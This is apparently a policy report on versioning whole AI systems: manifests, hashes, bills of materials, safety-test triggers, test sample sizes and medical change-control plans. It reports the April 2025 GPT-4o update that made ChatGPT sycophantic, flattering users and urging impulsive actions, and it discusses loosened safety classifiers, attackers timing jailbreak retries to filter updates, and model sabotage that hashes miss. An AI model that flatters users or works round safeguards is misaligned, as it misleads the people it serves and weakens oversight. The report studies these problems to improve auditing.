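The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 also uses the model as its unit, but adds the company's controls. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed it with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page document is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

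webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes its four layers. A company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models "during training and deployment" in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and an external auditor or evaluator checks this independently. An independent committee of the board receives their reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

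According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed to form a team to monitor "model safety", hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

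None of these deadlines depends on a model release or product change. Auditors would plausibly examine a biology classifier as one of a company's controls, but they would check whether it is "operating as intended". A classifier that the company has deliberately loosened meets that test if it blocks exactly what the company wants. The accord would be more useful here if the minimum standards due in January limited how far a company could loosen its safeguards.

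### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Company frameworks can cover changes that laws don't, but most frameworks focus on capability. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on its models and safeguards. It must also publish an analysis when it deploys a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analyzed. Changing a classifier does not trigger this analysis, because a classifier can't make a model more capable.

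The policy still covers safeguards through regular Risk Reports, which version 3.0 introduced in February 2026 and which are due every three to six months. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, each report must assess the overall risk and explain why Anthropic decided to continue development and deployment. If a weaker classifier changes the overall risk, the next report should account for it, but by then customers may have been using the system with that classifier for months.

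Whether outside review is required also depends on a model's capability. An independent third party has to review a Risk Report only if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. GovAI calls "highly capable" a very high bar. A large change to the safeguards of a less capable model would not require such a review.

An older version of Anthropic's policy shows that a capability trigger can include parts of the system. Version 2.0, from October 2024, called for a new assessment when a model had at least four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed. It also called for one after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's capabilities, which would include better prompts and harnesses. Safeguards were not part of this trigger either.

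OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has a broader trigger. It covers new frontier models, agents that substantially extend what AI can do, and updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if they mean an earlier report on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies. The framework's examples include releasing the weights, letting customers fine-tune the model and adding significant new features.

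According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company writes separate Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports, and an internal group of leaders reviews both before recommending whether to deploy. A new classifier could make the Safeguards Report obsolete while the Capabilities Report stays accurate. A new system prompt could do the same if the Safeguards Report relied on the old prompt's instructions. The framework's examples include neither change, but its general test fits both.

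In November 2026, OpenAI added safety cases to this process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and before release. Loosening a classifier after release does not move the model to a new stage, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would have to revise the safety case or hold another review. A safety case that relied on the old classifier's success rate would need revision for its conclusion to remain justified.

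The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a risk assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions of that model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Once a model reaches a critical capability level, meaning an ability that could cause severe harm without safeguards, DeepMind also reviews a safety case. Changing only a classifier would not require another risk assessment, but it could weaken a safety case that depended on the classifier.

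### A loosened biology classifier under each rule

Suppose a provider offers a chat app based on a frontier model that could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. Each month, the app's classifier blocks 980 of 1,000 dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 50,000 harmless ones. The provider retrains the classifier, which then wrongly blocks only 10,000 harmless requests but blocks 900 of the dangerous ones. The number of dangerous requests that reach the model rises from 20 to 100, while the model's weights stay the same.

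A capability test of the model without safeguards would give the same result before and after the change. The table shows whether each rule would still require a new assessment or report.

| Rule | New duty? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | A general chat app is not normally high-risk, and these rules start in December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No duty for a new model | The model is the same, but the provider must still keep its systemic risks under control |
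| EU Code of Practice | Probably yes | Five times as many dangerous requests reach the model, which could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Unclear | It depends on how the developer's framework defines a substantial modification |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not yet, then unclear | It starts in January 2027 with the same undefined term |
| White House Accord | No | An auditor may examine the classifier, but the change does not trigger a report |
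| Anthropic's policy | No separate analysis | The model is no more capable, though the next Risk Report should cover the change |
| OpenAI's framework | Probably yes | The old Safeguards Report may no longer apply |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Probably no new risk assessment | The model has no new capabilities, though its safety case may need revision |

Whether the Code and OpenAI's framework require a new report depends on the classifier's results. If the new classifier still stopped 980 dangerous requests and the only change was fewer mistaken blocks, the original safety argument would probably hold and neither would require a new report. Anthropic's August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology classifier may have been a harmless change of this kind, but the published results aren't enough to tell.

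The fivefold increase is not enough to show whether the change is material. The provider would also need to know which requests the new classifier misses. The 80 additional requests might all come from students who ask about dangerous viruses but have no laboratory, or one might come from a group that is ready to build a weapon.

"More capable" is also ambiguous if the old product used a fallback. Before the change, a weaker model may have answered the blocked biology questions. Afterward, the stronger model answers many of them, so users get a product that is much better at biology. This could count as a significant increase in capability if Anthropic's trigger applied to the product, but its policy refers to the model, so the increase probably doesn't count.

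If the provider made the opposite change, several of these rules would require more work for a safer product. Suppose it released a new frontier model that was slightly better at biology, along with a classifier that stopped 999 of 1,000 dangerous requests. SB 53 would require a transparency report because the model was new, even though far fewer dangerous requests would reach it. A new report makes sense because a thief could steal the stronger weights without the classifier. But that doesn't justify exempting the weaker classifier, which increases the risk from ordinary customers.

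The public may never learn how a company decided whether its change was significant. Updated reports under the Code go to the AI Office, and signatories do not have to publish them in full. OpenAI has promised to publish its findings with each frontier model release, but this promise would not necessarily cover a later change to a classifier. In California, a developer that concludes its modification was not substantial does not have to publish a new transparency report explaining why.

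## What would a version number for a whole system contain?

A version number for a whole system would identify a list of all the system's components, so changing any component would change the number. Engineers already have formats for most of this list, but the public identifiers of Claude and ChatGPT still specify little more than the weights. The list also can't show how much a change affects behavior, so someone would still have to run tests and judge the results.

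### A manifest for one assistant

A manifest is a file that lists a system's components and the version of each. Ordinary software has long had a similar file, the lockfile, which records the exact version of every package a program uses so that another engineer can rebuild it. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) call for an equivalent for AI. They consider a system properly versioned if its operator can identify, reconstruct and return to any configuration it has run before. They argue that AI systems fall short because nothing records which prompt, model and filters a company tested together.

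Suppose a pharmacy chain runs an assistant called Fern that answers parents' questions about medicines. Fern uses two models that the chain rents from an AI developer called Oak. Fern's manifest might look like this.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Snapshots | oak-large-0914, oak-small-0820 |
| System prompt | hash 7c1e |
| Classifiers | self-harm 3.2, poisons 1.8; Oak's own classifiers: unknown |
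| Router rules | version 12: questions about doses go to the large model, the rest to the small one |
| Fallback target | oak-small-0820 |
| Tools | web search 5.0, medicine-label database 2.1 |
| Settings | effort medium, temperature 0.7 |
| Surface | phone app |
| Date | 2 November 2026 |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one character gives a completely different one. The company hashes the manifest itself to get a single identifier for Fern. The codes here are invented and cut to four characters. The widely used SHA-256 method produces codes of 64 characters.

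The company must always enter the fields into the calculation in the same order, or one configuration could get two identifiers. It should also leave the date out of the calculation and keep it in a log, so that going back to an old configuration brings back the old identifier.

Suppose the manifest above gives the code a41f, and the company then makes three changes, one after another.

| Change | Field that changes | New identifier |
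|---|---|---|
| An engineer corrects a misspelling in the system prompt | System prompt, from 7c1e to e905 | 08bd |
| The company makes the poisons classifier less strict | Classifiers, from poisons 1.8 to 1.9 | c7d2 |
| Blocked requests go to an older model | Fallback target, from oak-small-0820 to oak-small-0311 | 5e60 |

If a parent complains about an answer from Fern c7d2, an investigator knows that the looser classifier was running and that the fallback had not yet changed. Undoing all three changes restores a41f.

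A manifest also needs to record which components belong together. Fern searches its label database using an index built by a separate small model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers. If an engineer updates that small model but keeps the old index, Fern may retrieve the wrong labels without any error message. Package managers reject combinations of packages with conflicting requirements, and Cesarano and Monperrus want AI lockfiles to make the same kind of check.

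### What a hash proves

Correcting the misspelling changed Fern's identifier as completely as loosening the classifier did, because a hash function produces a very different code after any change, however small. The manifest is more informative because it shows which field changed, but a change from 7c1e to e905 could mean one corrected letter or the removal of every rule about doses.

Behavior can also change while the identifier stays the same. Web searches return new pages every day, and an unintended serving fault like those of August 2025 might not alter anything on the list. The company could list the serving software too, but the list would be very long. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI and found that it depended on 11,508 packages, with about 392 million lines of code in total. In practice a company would give the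 whole serving setup one version and keep the details in a separate file.

A hash of the weights is also limited because it shows that two files are identical but not how the developer produced them. With ordinary software, an outsider can sometimes rebuild a program from its source code and check that the hashes match. This check doesn't work for a neural network because training it twice gives different weights. An attacker who took over the training computers could therefore sabotage a model without the hash revealing it.

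### Bills of materials

The closest thing to a manifest in wide use is the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components. Companies use it mainly to check whether a newly discovered security flaw affects them. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), a guide from the American cybersecurity agency and its partners abroad, names two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, both of which can now describe AI.

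SPDX gained fields for models and datasets in April 2024. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 90 people worked on them. When a multinational software company tried the new fields, they could supply everything on its internal ethics and legal checklists, and software could fill in 40% of the fields automatically for models from other suppliers.

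Practitioners had asked for configuration and deployment fields, but the group left them out because the information was hard to capture. These are the fields a system version needs most. The group has proposed them for SPDX 3.1, whose first release candidate opened for review in January 2026.

CycloneDX can already list configurations as components, alongside models and source code, so it could probably hold Fern's manifest today. But the serial number on a CycloneDX file is not a system version, because under Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard*, every newly generated file should get its own serial number even if the contents are the same.

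The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) lists the minimum that a bill of materials for AI should contain. The list comes close to a system manifest, with fields for the system's version, its components and the date of its latest update, a hash of each model, and security controls such as input and output filters. It is voluntary, though, and has no field specifically for the system prompt. CISA's general guide also allows suppliers to omit files that aren't code. A supplier could follow both documents and leave out the prompt, even though Fable 5's self-harm tests suggest that prompts can have large effects on safety.

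Adoption of AI bills of materials is at an early stage. OWASP, the nonprofit behind CycloneDX, first published its *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* in March 2026. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, 2026) presents a tool that automatically generates SPDX bills for AI and reports that such tools are still scarce.

### Registries and linked documents

A bill of materials describes one release, so a company that wants to know which versions have run together needs a record that covers all its releases. *Multi-Level Co-Versioning*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, recommends tracking versions at two levels, one for the data, code and settings used to make a model and one for how models and ordinary software fit together in a product. Both can go into a shared "co-versioning registry". Fern's registry would show, for example, that the looser poisons classifier has only ever run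 with the corrected prompt. If someone undoes the correction and keeps the classifier, Fern will be in a configuration that nobody has tried.

CSIRO gives three examples of registries in use: a model registry on Databricks, an Amazon tool that tracks training runs and experiments, and Data Version Control, a program that tracks datasets and models together. All three mainly cover how models are made, not the prompts and filters added later. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) had already complained in *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* that work on responsible AI concentrated on algorithms at the expense of systems. CSIRO also warns that a registry costs money to maintain and that capturing every dependency is hard in a complex system that changes often.

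The software company Red Hat has proposed a system card that records the safety problems the system's developer has fixed, and has published one for its own customer chatbot, Ask Red Hat. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea and gives each safety problem an identifier, such as ASH-2025-0142, modeled on the CVE numbers that security engineers use for software flaws.

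In their worked example, users of an invented health chatbot discover that they can get dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The company rewrites the instructions of a separate safety-check model and adds a line to the main system prompt. The card moves from version 1.2 to 1.3, and its changelog names the problem, the fix and the affected components. No weights change, so a model name or snapshot ID would stay the same.

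For now, each company would assign its own problem numbers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues admit that this could produce overlapping numbers and confusion, and would prefer a central body to assign them. Without one, two companies could give the same jailbreak different numbers, and customers could not tell whether both had fixed it.

*Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, by TAIRC, a group that works on AI documentation, recommends three separate, dated documents that refer to one another by version. The model card would describe the weights, the system card the assembled product, and the evaluation report a particular test. If Fern gained a new tool, the company would revise the system card but not the model card, and the version references would show which test results came from the old configuration. TAIRC accepts presenting the material as one long document, which would be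 easier to find and read, provided that the three underlying records stay separate. The Anthropic card whose tables switch between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 shows why readers would benefit from separate records.

Test reports need versions of their own, because a change in scoring can alter a result even when the system stays the same. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, requires a new major version whenever the meaning of a field changes. The old and new versions then both stay in use for at least 90 days.

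### Major, minor and patch numbers for behavior

Many programs have three-part version numbers such as 4.2.1. Under the usual rules, called semantic versioning, the first number (major) goes up when a change may break other people's software, the second (minor) when the developer adds something without breaking anything, and the third (patch) when the developer fixes a bug. A hash can't show which kind of change was made, because every kind simply produces a different hash.

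In ordinary software, a developer can often tell from the code which part of the version number to raise. Deleting a function that customers call, for example, is a breaking change. With AI, a harmless-looking edit can be a breaking change even if the interface stays the same. *What Semantic Versioning Actually Means for AI Agents*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, gives the example of an order-processing agent that starts declining 8% more orders after a small prompt edit. This is a breaking change for the shop, even though every reply still has the right format.

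The post proposes a separate number for each of four parts: the agent's reasoning procedure, its prompts and policies, its model, and its tools. An engineer comparing two deployments can then see which part differs. But safety filters share a number with ordinary instructions, so an update that loosens a filter can look like one that only changes the tone. Four numbers also can't show whether two changes that are harmless separately cause a problem together. The post's better idea is to tie the numbers to tests. A customer might require the agent to complete at least 94% of its tasks, and a release that scored lower could not count as minor.

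*ECM Contracts* (2026) applies semantic versioning to software modules that give robots new abilities. It defines a change as major if it could invalidate an existing combination of modules or an earlier approval. A module that needs new permissions or recovers differently from errors may therefore need a new major number even if other programs call it in the same way. This definition suits safety well because people would know from a new major number that the old approval may no longer hold.

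Classifying Fern's three changes still takes judgment. The corrected misspelling is probably a patch, but if the misspelled word was the name of a drug, the model might now follow a rule it had sometimes missed. A product manager might call the less strict poisons classifier a minor improvement because it lets more worried parents find out whether the berries their child ate are dangerous. A safety reviewer might call it major because more people with bad intentions may get answers too. The older fallback model should count as major until tests show that it refuses dangerous requests as reliably as the one it replaced.

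Tests don't always show whether a change is a patch. Suppose Fern handles 95% of self-harm conversations well and a new version would handle only 92%. With 200 test conversations per version, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 5 points, so the company could easily miss the decline and call the change a patch. With 1,000 conversations per version, the margin is about 2 points, and the company would probably detect the decline.

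A company could publish both kinds of identifier, as in "Fern 5.0.0 (5e60)". An investigator could use the code to find the exact configuration. The company would choose the number based on its own judgment of how much had changed, and if it misjudged this, it could revise the number without changing the code.

### Counting configurations

Suppose a larger company has 3 snapshots, 4 system prompts, 5 sets of classifiers, 2 routers and 6 sets of tools, and any of them can go together. The number of configurations is

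*3 × 4 × 5 × 2 × 6 = 720*

A program can calculate an identifying hash for each of these 720 configurations in an instant, but testing them all is difficult. At 1,000 conversations per configuration, the company would need 720,000 conversations for one risk alone. Letting users choose among seven effort levels would raise the number of configurations to 5,040.

Most of the 720 configurations may never run. A registry would show which ones customers receive, and there might be only a dozen. The company can also group configurations into families whose members should behave alike for a particular risk.

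For self-harm conversations, suppose the tools make no difference, the four prompts contain only two different sets of self-harm instructions, and the five classifier sets include only two versions of the self-harm classifier. That leaves 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 24 families. Prompt injection would need a different grouping, because an agent that can send email is at greater risk than one that can only read it. If the six tool sets fall into three levels of access, and the prompts and classifiers again form two groups each, there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 72 families. A configuration therefore belongs to several families at once, one for each risk, so a single family number can't replace its identifier.

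Each grouping is an assumption that its members behave similarly. An engineer might group two tool sets because neither can send email, then discover that one of them retrieves web pages that trigger a classifier, which switches the system to a weaker fallback model. Testing a few randomly chosen members of each family would catch some of these mistakes.

Another method, used in software testing, is to choose configurations so that every pair of components appears together at least once. Here 30 configurations are enough, and fewer would not be, because the 6 tool sets and 5 classifier sets alone make 30 pairs. This method takes few tests to look for two components that work badly together, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when three particular components are combined.

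### Secret filters and outside auditors

Companies have good reason to keep some of a manifest's contents secret, because someone who knows a classifier's exact rules can write requests that narrowly avoid them. Sidhpurwala and colleagues reply that critics of open-source software feared publishing code would help attackers, but public scrutiny led to faster repairs. They would publish a system's design and known types of problem, but share attack prompts and filter thresholds only with trusted people. The comparison with open source is imperfect, since outsiders can't repair a filter they aren't allowed to see.

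Public hashes offer a compromise between publishing a system's files and keeping them secret. On the day of a release, the company publishes a manifest that contains hashes of the system prompt and the classifier rules but not the files themselves. When the company later gives the files to an auditor, the auditor hashes them and compares the results with the published hashes. If they match, the company has not swapped in a more flattering version since the release.

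Hashing alone doesn't protect short secrets. If a classifier blocks requests that score above a threshold between 0.00 and 1.00, the threshold has only 101 possible values to two decimal places, and an attacker could hash all of them and look for a match. The company can prevent this by adding a long random string to the threshold before hashing it and giving the string only to the auditor.

Matching hashes prove that the company had these files on the release day, but not that it used them. An auditor could check whether it did by sending the same test requests to the live product and to a copy built from the files, and testing whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain. The outside auditors that AI companies have agreed to hire under the White House Accord could do this if their contracts gave them enough access. Hardware that certifies what it is running may eventually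 help. Cesarano and Monperrus consider it promising for certifying how a model was trained, but it does not yet work at the scale of the largest training runs.

Even a bare version number reveals something useful to attackers. When the poisons classifier goes from 1.8 to 1.9, they know that it is a good time to retry old attacks. The company could show the new number to auditors immediately and to the public a few days later.

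If something stays out of the public version, readers should at least know that it exists. CISA wants suppliers to distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding. TAIRC would also have them say why they are withholding it and who can see it, so that nobody mistakes an unpublished test for one that was never run. Keeping a public and a private manifest need not double the work, because software from Sidhpurwala and colleagues can generate both versions of a card from the same data.

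### Experiments and memory

Companies often test a change on a small share of users, so a product may not have a single version on a given day. If a company runs five such experiments at once and assigns users to each independently, 2⁵ = 32 configurations are in use.

Cesarano and Monperrus propose that the serving software attach a version to every response, recording the model, prompt, search index, filters and settings that produced it. They describe a company whose assistant gets worse during two weeks in which engineers rebuild the search index, tighten a filter and edit the prompt. The team needs these records to tell which change caused the decline, by comparing answers from before and after each one, as long as the changes didn't all happen at once.

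Mainstream serving software does not do this yet, according to Cesarano and Monperrus. An app could still show a short code next to each answer for users to include in a complaint. The code need not reveal which experiment a user is in, so it would not spoil the results.

If an assistant remembers its users, the manifest should include the software that writes and retrieves memories but not the memories themselves. In the notation *B = f(W, P, C, T, R, S, H)*, memories belong to *H*, the material a configuration works on. They give the model different text for each user, so counting them as part of the system would give every user a separate version that changed after almost every conversation.

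Leaving stored memories out of the version keeps the number of versions manageable, but two parents who use the same version of Fern can then get different answers because one of them once mentioned a child's kidney disease. An investigator would need that parent's stored memories as well as the version, and should have to ask the parent's permission to read them. Personal settings are easier to handle because a product offers a limited number of them, so the tag can include the user's choices.

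### Several companies in one product

Fern's answers depend on the pharmacy chain, Oak, and perhaps a cloud company and a search provider. The chain can keep its own prompt fixed, but it doesn't control Oak's classifiers, and if Oak retires a model, the chain can no longer run the old configuration. Cesarano and Monperrus call this the hardest case, because a version listed in a lockfile can be used only if the supplier is willing to provide it.

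Customers of model APIs can fix the weights by choosing a snapshot ID, so the claim that they have no way to select a version goes too far. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalog of common faults in programs that use language models, advises developers to always use a snapshot ID and record it. But Oak can still change its filters and serving software, so the ID doesn't give the customer control of the rest of the system.

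Linked manifests would solve part of this. Oak would publish an identifier for its side of the service, and the chain would include it in Fern's manifest without needing to know what it covered. A change by Oak would then change Fern's identifier too. CISA already allows a bill of materials to link to suppliers' bills instead of repeating them, if the recipient can open the links. The chain could also require Oak by contract to announce changes and keep old versions available for a set time. A small customer has little power to demand this, so its manifest may still list Oak's classifiers as "unknown". An investigator reading that entry would at least know to ask Oak.

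### Too many notices to read

A cloud product can change several times a day. CISA acknowledges that sending a new bill of materials each time could overwhelm both the supplier and the customer. If Fern's company and its suppliers together change ten components twice a month each, the customer gets 20 notices a month for one product, most of them about corrected spelling or faster servers.

Most of these notices are for software to read. CISA suggests that customers could retrieve the current list through an API when they need it. Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe automatic checks that stop a release if the safety filter has gone back to an older version or if a known problem has no recorded fix. Engineers would need to be able to override the filter check, because going back to an old filter is the quickest remedy when a new one fails.

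People could choose to hear only about major changes, or about changes that affect a risk they care about. A school might want a message whenever a filter for self-harm changes, while a programmer might want to hear only about changes to tools. This works only if the company classifies its changes honestly, since it could avoid attention by calling a major change a patch. Public hashes make such mislabeling easier to catch, because outsiders can see which component changed and test the product.

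## Which changes should trigger a new safety test?

A change needs a new safety test if it could make the product more dangerous, but companies often can't tell in advance which changes will. In April 2025, OpenAI released what it expected to be a fairly subtle update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, or too eager to flatter and agree with users, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI had tested the update before release, but none of those tests measured sycophancy.

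### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal, a score used in training to make some kinds of answer more likely, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. These ratings can favor agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

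The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says it endorsed harmful ideas.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated behavior tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers, who chat with each new model before launch, reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable A/B results and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test had the same weakness as the new reward signal, because both relied on users' approval as a sign of quality. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the week of the withdrawal, likewise attributes the problem to too much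 focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. During that time, some users presumably had the old weights with the new prompt, a combination OpenAI had little chance to test. A strict rule against releasing untested changes would have delayed the prompt edit, so the rule needs an exception for urgent repairs, which should be tested soon afterward.

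OpenAI then changed its release rules. Problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality can now block a launch, even if the A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' impressions. The company added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. For the October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and later published safety tests of the old and new versions.

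### Three rules for deciding when to test

A company could decide when to test by looking at which component changed, how large the change was, or how the product now behaves.

| Rule | The April 2025 update | A plausible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Component: test any new weights | Requires a test | A company deletes the self-harm instructions from its system prompt and tests nothing |
| Size: test after a large increase in computing power or capability | Probably requires no test | A short training run makes the model flatter users without making it more capable |
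| Behavior: run a fixed test suite on every change | Runs the suite, but the update passes | The suite has no test for the new fault |

The component rule is the easiest to apply because nobody has to judge how much a change matters. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a strict version for AI agents. When a supplier releases a new version of the language model, the company using the model suspends its agent until the agent passes a new validation. That may be practical for an agent that processes invoices, but suspending a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would itself cause harm.

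A rule about "new weights" also has to specify which component's weights count. Anthropic's August 2026 update to Fable 5, for example, retrained the classifier and not the main model. Extending the rule to every component would cover classifiers and prompts, but then correcting a misspelling in a prompt would require as much testing as replacing the model. Engineers might put off useful repairs to avoid the testing.

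The size rule works for dangerous abilities, because a model that is much better at biology clearly needs a new biology test. It works less well for side effects. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, trained language models for narrow purposes and compared their answers to multiple-choice questions before and after. In one case, training a Qwen model on medicine changed 9.9% of its answers on other subjects. Most of these changes, 7.7% of all the answers on those subjects, were from right to wrong or the reverse. Yet average accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 points, so an evaluator using a threshold for average capability would see only a slight improvement.

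The behavior rule can catch a fault whatever its cause, and it works best where software can check the answers. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends replaying recorded faults after every update to an agent that helps run industrial equipment, and accepting the update only if a separate validator approves the agent's decisions. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose similar checks for companies that build on another company's model, which may change without notice. They leave open how to set reliable thresholds for systems whose answers vary from run to run.

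A fixed test suite also becomes less informative if a developer trains or edits its product to pass the tests. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, which they expect to reduce the problem but not eliminate it. If an AI model grades the answers, scores may also change when that model's developer updates it, even if the product being tested stays the same. A company can check for this by having the updated model regrade the old answers.

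Abraham and Bucknall would combine the three rules and attach a different duty to each. A company would record any change to a component, including a prompt or classifier, in a public log. A measurable drift in behavior would require updated documentation. A large change in capability or in refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full safety evaluation. Correcting a misspelling would therefore take little work, and a much looser biology classifier would still require a full evaluation if the tests covered the whole product. But the company would have to run some tests after every change to know which duty applied. The proposal's numerical thresholds are also only illustrative.

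Outsiders could not easily enforce such a system today. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their models through APIs. None gave customers a way to verify that the system answering them was the one in the published safety tests. Six had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it, so the researchers also propose legal protection for people who test products in good faith.

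### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose a product responds acceptably in 96% of difficult conversations, and a new version does so in only 90%. A company needs about 280 conversations with each version to detect this drop reliably, and about 6,700 with each to detect a drop from 96% to 95%.

These figures assume a significance level of 5% and a power of 80%. The first means that if the versions are equally good, the test has a 5% chance of reporting a difference anyway. The second means that if the fall is real, the test has an 80% chance of detecting it. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the two versions' true rates of acceptable conversations, the number needed for each version is approximately

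*n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and power. For the larger fall, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.09) / 0.06², or about 280. For the smaller one, it is 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0475) / 0.01², or about 6,700. Detecting a small fall requires a very large test because the difference is squared in the denominator.

The next table shows how far the rate must fall from 96% before a test of a given size has an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

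| Conversations per version | Acceptable conversations after the fall |
|---|---|
| 50 | 78% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 280 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 93% |
| 6,700 | 95% |

Tests of long conversations are often small because each conversation takes many exchanges and careful grading. Anthropic's self-harm test of Fable 5 used roughly 50 conversations per configuration. That was enough to detect the gap between 58% and 96%, but a test that size would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a drop from 96% to 90%. Small tests can therefore show that having a system prompt matters, but they are poorly suited to checking edits to it.

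Companies can run fewer test conversations if they give both versions the same scenarios. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends this, along with repeated runs of each case. Suppose that the old version succeeds and the new one fails in 7% of scenarios, and the reverse happens in 1%. The success rate still falls from 96% to 90%, but about 170 scenarios are now enough. The reduction may be smaller in long conversations, because the two versions' first replies can lead the simulated user in different directions.

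Frequent edits cause two further problems. If a company makes 20 harmless edits in a month and tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Small declines can also add up. Suppose six edits each lower the rate by one point, from 96% to 90%. If the company compares each version only with the one before it, using 280 conversations per version, it has about an 8% chance of detecting the first decline and a similar chance at each later step. The company should therefore also compare new versions with a fixed baseline, such as the last version that had a full safety test.

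Testing every edit for a one-point decline would take 134,000 new conversations a month, even if the company reused its baseline results. It would be more practical to run a small test on each edit to catch severe faults and a large test on the month's accumulated changes.

If a company releases every new version unless a test shows a statistically significant decline, it has an incentive to run small tests, because a test of 50 conversations will rarely detect one. The company could instead require evidence that the new version is at most three points worse. If both versions have a true rate of 96%, it needs about 670 conversations with each for an 80% chance of showing this with a 95% confidence interval. Under this rule, the company can't release an update until it has tested enough, and more testing improves its chance of being able to release a safe one.

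### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators have a way to avoid a new review for every update. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make to a device and how it will test them. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022. The UK regulator, the MHRA, also supports them, although the UK's device rules do not yet formally include them, according to its *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report*.

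FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts, and FDA kept all three in the current version of August 2025:

- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the planned changes and what each should do to the device's performance.
- **Modification protocol.** It sets out the data, retraining methods, tests, pass marks and update procedures for each change.
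- **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will limit the risks.

For software that examines photographs of skin, a plan might allow retraining on more images and support for another brand of camera. If the retrained software meets the pass marks, the manufacturer can release it. The manufacturer will probably need a new authorization if the software fails or if a significant change falls outside the plan. A plan therefore combines a component rule, which limits what may change, with a behavior rule, which sets the test in advance.

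The law also sets a fixed baseline for manufacturers who bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version FDA authorized before any changes were made under that plan. This makes it harder for a series of small updates to lower the standard unnoticed.

Few manufacturers use these plans. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found them for only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The researchers call this a missed opportunity but have not identified why so few manufacturers use the plans. So there is little experience with such plans, even for medical devices.

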